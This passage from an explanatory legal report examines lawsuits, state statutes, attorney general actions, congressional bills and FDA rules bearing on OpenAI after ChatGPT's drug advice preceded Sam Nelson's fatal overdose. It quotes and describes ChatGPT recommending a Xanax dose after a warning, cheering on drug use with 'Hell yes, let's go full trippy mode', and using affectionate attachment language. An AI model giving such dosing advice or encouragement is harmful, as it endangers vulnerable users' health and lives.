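It is also uncertain whether a company "practises" when its software generates advice that no employee has read. If a judge accepts that it does, the parents must still show that the advice was bad and contributed to Nelson's death, since the missing licence did not make the mixture more dangerous. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, said in the press release that a doctor who had given the same advice would face severe consequences. That may be true, but mainly because the advice was careless.

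Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI that applies a similar theory to legal advice. A user asked ChatGPT how to undo a settlement agreement, and the other party to the settlement accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence.

### The two California statutes from 2026

The parents cite two state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months after Nelson died. Civil Code section 1714.46, which PPC Land misnumbers as 1741.46, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits AI systems from using terms that imply that their health advice comes from a licensed professional.

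California courts presume that a new law does not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A law about trial procedure can apply to later trials about older events, unless it changes the legal consequences of what someone did before the law took effect.

Section 1714.46 has the better chance of applying, because it controls what a defendant may argue in court and the parents sued after it took effect. OpenAI could object that removing a defence changes the consequences of its conduct in 2025. The dispute may not matter much, since OpenAI has not blamed an autonomous AI in its public statements. The law still lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so the parents would still face their hardest problems.

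Section 4999.9 is very unlikely to support damages for Nelson's death, because it regulates conduct and the conduct in this case ended in May 2025. The parents might use it to seek an order about what ChatGPT does from now on. Even then, the law covers words that imply a licensed person is giving the advice. The parents argue that tailored doses and predictions based on Nelson's weight are enough, but ChatGPT does not pose as a doctor in any of the published replies. Health licensing boards are also the law's main enforcers, so private plaintiffs would probably have to rely on it through the Unfair Competition Law.

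Bloomberg Law describes the claim under this statute as separate, but PPC Land does not include it among the nine claims. The parents may have made it part of their unfair competition claim.

### The status of the case

California courts can assign similar lawsuits from different counties to one judge. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved this for 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, grouped as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request, while Adam Raine's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over.

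Turner-Scott was not one of the 12, because the parents filed it three months later. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. Public reports do not show whether Turner-Scott is among them. Tech Justice Law lists the case as active in the same court and gives the filing date as its last update.

The parents' lawsuit would fit naturally among the consolidated California cases against OpenAI. It has the same main defendants, model and some of the same lawyers as the original cases, and it also raises the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. But most of the early cases concern suicide, delusions or emotional dependence, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), while Nelson's parents also have to prove what caused an accidental overdose. Joining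 would let them share documents from OpenAI and rulings on common questions, but it could also mean a long wait. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a July hearing that lawyers expected at least 50 lawsuits and that the litigation could last for years.

### Later lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who survived blood clots in his lungs, also sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often given in religious language, led him to delay care, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He said in a Tech Justice Law press release that ChatGPT had attributed his symptoms to the wrong cause for six weeks. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

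Winters can testify about what he understood and what he would have done with better advice, while Nelson's parents have to infer this about their son from the logs. The public accounts of Winters's illness also mention no alcohol or recreational drugs, so two of the arguments OpenAI can make about Nelson don't apply to him.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died in 2026, filed a similar lawsuit later that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If she received the schedule after 1 January 2026, their case could test California's new statutes without the timing problem Nelson's parents face.

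## What legislators and state attorneys have done

In September 2026, Leila Turner-Scott asked the US Congress who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice, according to an NDTV summary carried in CINA Radio's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026). Florida had already sued OpenAI, and eight more states followed in October. Most of the new chatbot laws and bills protect children or people who mention suicide, so few would have changed ChatGPT's answer to a 19-year-old who asked whether Xanax would help with nausea.

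### Turner-Scott's testimony and earlier hearings

Mathrubhumi and NDTV both reported her testimony on 18 September. Neither outlet's summary names the committee or connects her with a bill. Both repeat her claim that ChatGPT had called the combination safe. But a law against telling users that a dangerous mixture is safe might not cover what ChatGPT wrote on 31 May 2025, which was a warning followed by a dose.

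Congress had been hearing from bereaved parents for a year. On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the safety of chatbots. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls it the first major hearing on the subject. The witnesses included Megan Garcia, Adam Raine's father Matthew, and a mother who testified as Jane Doe. All three spoke about children who used chatbots while under 18.

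A House hearing two months later dealt more closely with Nelson's situation. A staff memo for the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (2025) said that many people ask general-purpose chatbots for medical advice, and that little data existed on how many users were minors or how long people spent chatting. Experts told the panel that none of the most widely used chatbots are bound by the standards for licensed professionals, Scripps News reported. They suggested that Congress fund research into the gaps, partly through the National Institutes of Health.

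### Bills in Congress

A Senate committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 after families testified, according to *Hawley champions GUARD Act* (Koch, 2026). It is mainly a child safety bill. The version that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages.

One part of that version would have covered Nelson, because it required every chatbot to tell users of any age that it does not provide medical services and that they should consult a licensed professional. The chatbot would have to say this at the start of a conversation and regularly afterwards. But Nelson had dismissed a similar referral in November 2023, and the notice would have been hard to take seriously when ChatGPT was also recommending a dose of Xanax.

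On 13 May 2026, the day after Nelson's parents sued, OpenAI endorsed a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from several harms, including drug use. It defines a minor as someone under 17, so Nelson was too old to be covered, and the endorsement does not commit OpenAI to anything in cases like his.

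The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would have no age limit. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. That would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, though Nelson's parents would still have to prove what caused his death. The bill would not prescribe how AI systems answer drug questions, but it would discourage bad answers by exposing companies to damages.

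Hawley announced another liability bill at a hearing on 30 September 2026. It concerns attacks by AI agents, which can take actions on a computer without a person approving each step. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A law limited to such attacks would not help Sam Nelson's family, because ChatGPT only wrote replies to Sam.

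### What a state can do that parents cannot

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit companies from misleading customers. To win under such a law, a state may need to show only that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safer than it was. The state does not have to prove that a particular reply caused a death, which is the hardest part of the parents' case.

States can also demand documents before they sue, and they are not bound by a user's agreement to OpenAI's terms. Florida's consumer protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $10 million, but the two sides would probably dispute whether each advertisement, user or reply counts as a violation.

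Public enforcement has drawbacks for families. Penalties go to the state, the attorney general chooses which harms to emphasise, and a company can often settle without admitting anything. A settlement might also leave the company's internal records sealed, and those records could contain the answers to many open questions about Nelson's conversations.

### The lawsuits by Florida and eight other states

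Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Attorney General James Uthmeier called it the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and accused OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Much of the case is about children, and the first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page for parents.

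Legislators and state attorneys have given less attention to adults' health questions. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports Florida's allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice. According to State AG Report, Florida says OpenAI failed to warn about the risks of self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction. Nelson's death from an accidental overdose does not clearly fall under any of these, although his parents could argue that ChatGPT was habit-forming.

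Florida is seeking damages, restitution for consumers, civil penalties, court orders and the surrender of profits. It also cites chat logs connected to the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which are part of a criminal investigation. The publicity may also put pressure on OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* said the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose the lawsuit to investors.

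Less than two weeks later, a coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on many topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In that reply, OpenAI did not mention adults, who would get little from protections based on age.

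Court orders about medical advice, if the states win them, could protect people like Nelson more directly than most of the new statutes. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as reliable on health until it had evidence for the claim. Nelson believed that ChatGPT "had to be right", but it is not known whether he got that idea from OpenAI's marketing.

### Pennsylvania and the unlicensed practice of medicine

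Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot when it sued Character.AI in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Pennsylvania then sued the same company over the unlicensed practice of medicine, alleging that a character on the service claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional and that they should not rely on them for professional advice.

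The Pennsylvania case involves a false claim to hold a licence, which is easy to prove from a screenshot without judging whether the advice was good. ChatGPT made no such claim in the published excerpts, so a Pennsylvania victory based on false credentials would be of limited use against OpenAI. A ruling that software can practise medicine by recommending treatment, whether or not it claims to hold a licence, would help Nelson's parents much more.

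Private plaintiffs are making that broader argument in California. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

### State laws on chatbots

Several states passed chatbot laws in 2025, but none of those in the table below applied to Nelson's conversations in California that May. The table shows how each would have applied if it had been in force there on his last night. It includes a California bill, AB 1064, that never became law.

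| Law or bill | What it covers | What it would have required on 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | A referral to a crisis service, but only if he had expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | A notice that he was not talking to a human |
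| Illinois's law on AI therapy, in force since August 2025 | Therapy offered to the public | Probably nothing, since he was not using ChatGPT as a therapist that night |
| California's section 4999.9, in force since January 2026 | Terms implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Probably nothing, because ChatGPT did not pose as a doctor |
| California's AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Companion chatbots for children | Nothing, because he was 19 |

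SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably meets the definition, because it remembered facts about Nelson, told him "Love you too" and said it was there whenever he needed to talk. OpenAI might still argue that the law does not cover ChatGPT because it is a general assistant.

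Even so, SB 243 would have made little difference. It requires reminders every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors. Its main safeguard for adults is the protocol on suicide and self-harm, but Nelson's last known question was about nausea. The protocol might have been more relevant to the overdose report of 17 May, but ChatGPT recognised that emergency without it.

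SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. To sue under the law, a family in the Nelsons' position would have to identify something it required that the company failed to do.

New York's law also requires its notice for adults, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. During a ten-hour conversation about cough syrup, Nelson would have received it at the start and about three more times. He already knew ChatGPT was not human, and the law does not require a notice about what a chatbot cannot assess.

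AB 1064 was the only one of the five that directly addressed encouraging drug use. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage them to harm themselves or use drugs or alcohol. ChatGPT's "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" is a clear example of such encouragement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions were so broad that they could amount to a ban on minors using these tools.

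### The FDA and consumer health chatbots

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided the doctor can check the reasoning behind a recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

In practice, the FDA has not regulated general chatbots. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on software for doctors and on low-risk wellness products. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it only provided information. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

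The FDA can judge a product's intended use by how the company promotes it and how people use it, as well as by what the company says it is for. OpenAI publicises how many people ask ChatGPT about health and how its models score on medical tests, which gives the agency some basis for regulating ChatGPT Health. The argument is weaker for the version Nelson used, which OpenAI offered for almost any purpose. Although ChatGPT's last known reply resembled treatment, the FDA normally judges the intended use of a whole product, not one answer.

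If the FDA had treated ChatGPT as a medical device, OpenAI might have needed to submit evidence of safety before ChatGPT offered medical advice, depending on how risky the agency considered it. OpenAI would also have had to report a death to the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning that ChatGPT may have contributed to it. No comparable duty applied to ChatGPT, and the public learned of Nelson's death because his mother went to a newspaper.

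The FDA has paid more attention to products that companies sell as treatment. Its digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised at that point. A company that openly offers an AI treatment for addiction could therefore face stricter rules than one whose general chatbot advises users on drug doses.

### Objections to new rules

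AI companies object to following different rules in each state and generally prefer a national standard. President Trump took their side in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In the same order, he called for a federal law that would override many of them but leave states' child safety rules in place. That exemption would not cover a state law protecting adults from dangerous drug advice.

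Other objections concern access to information. Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told the House panel that general chatbots can offer affordable, immediate information about mental health, a space without judgment, and referrals to care. Wei also described serious dangers, including crisis blind spots, so the testimony is not an argument against regulation, but it does suggest that a rule broad enough to stop chatbots from discussing health would deprive some people of help they now get.

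Age checks like those in the GUARD Act could also discourage people from asking about drugs, because some use chatbots to stay anonymous. Adults who have to show identification may worry that the company will link their ID to their questions about illegal drugs. Nelson was an adult, so he would have passed the check and received the same advice.

Liability could have a similar effect if companies responded by refusing every drug question, including those about which drugs not to mix. Legislators could reduce that risk by making companies liable for recommending doses but not for giving accurate warnings. The access objection hardly applies to a duty to report deaths, or to a requirement that a chatbot take a recent overdose into account, because neither would stop anyone from getting information.
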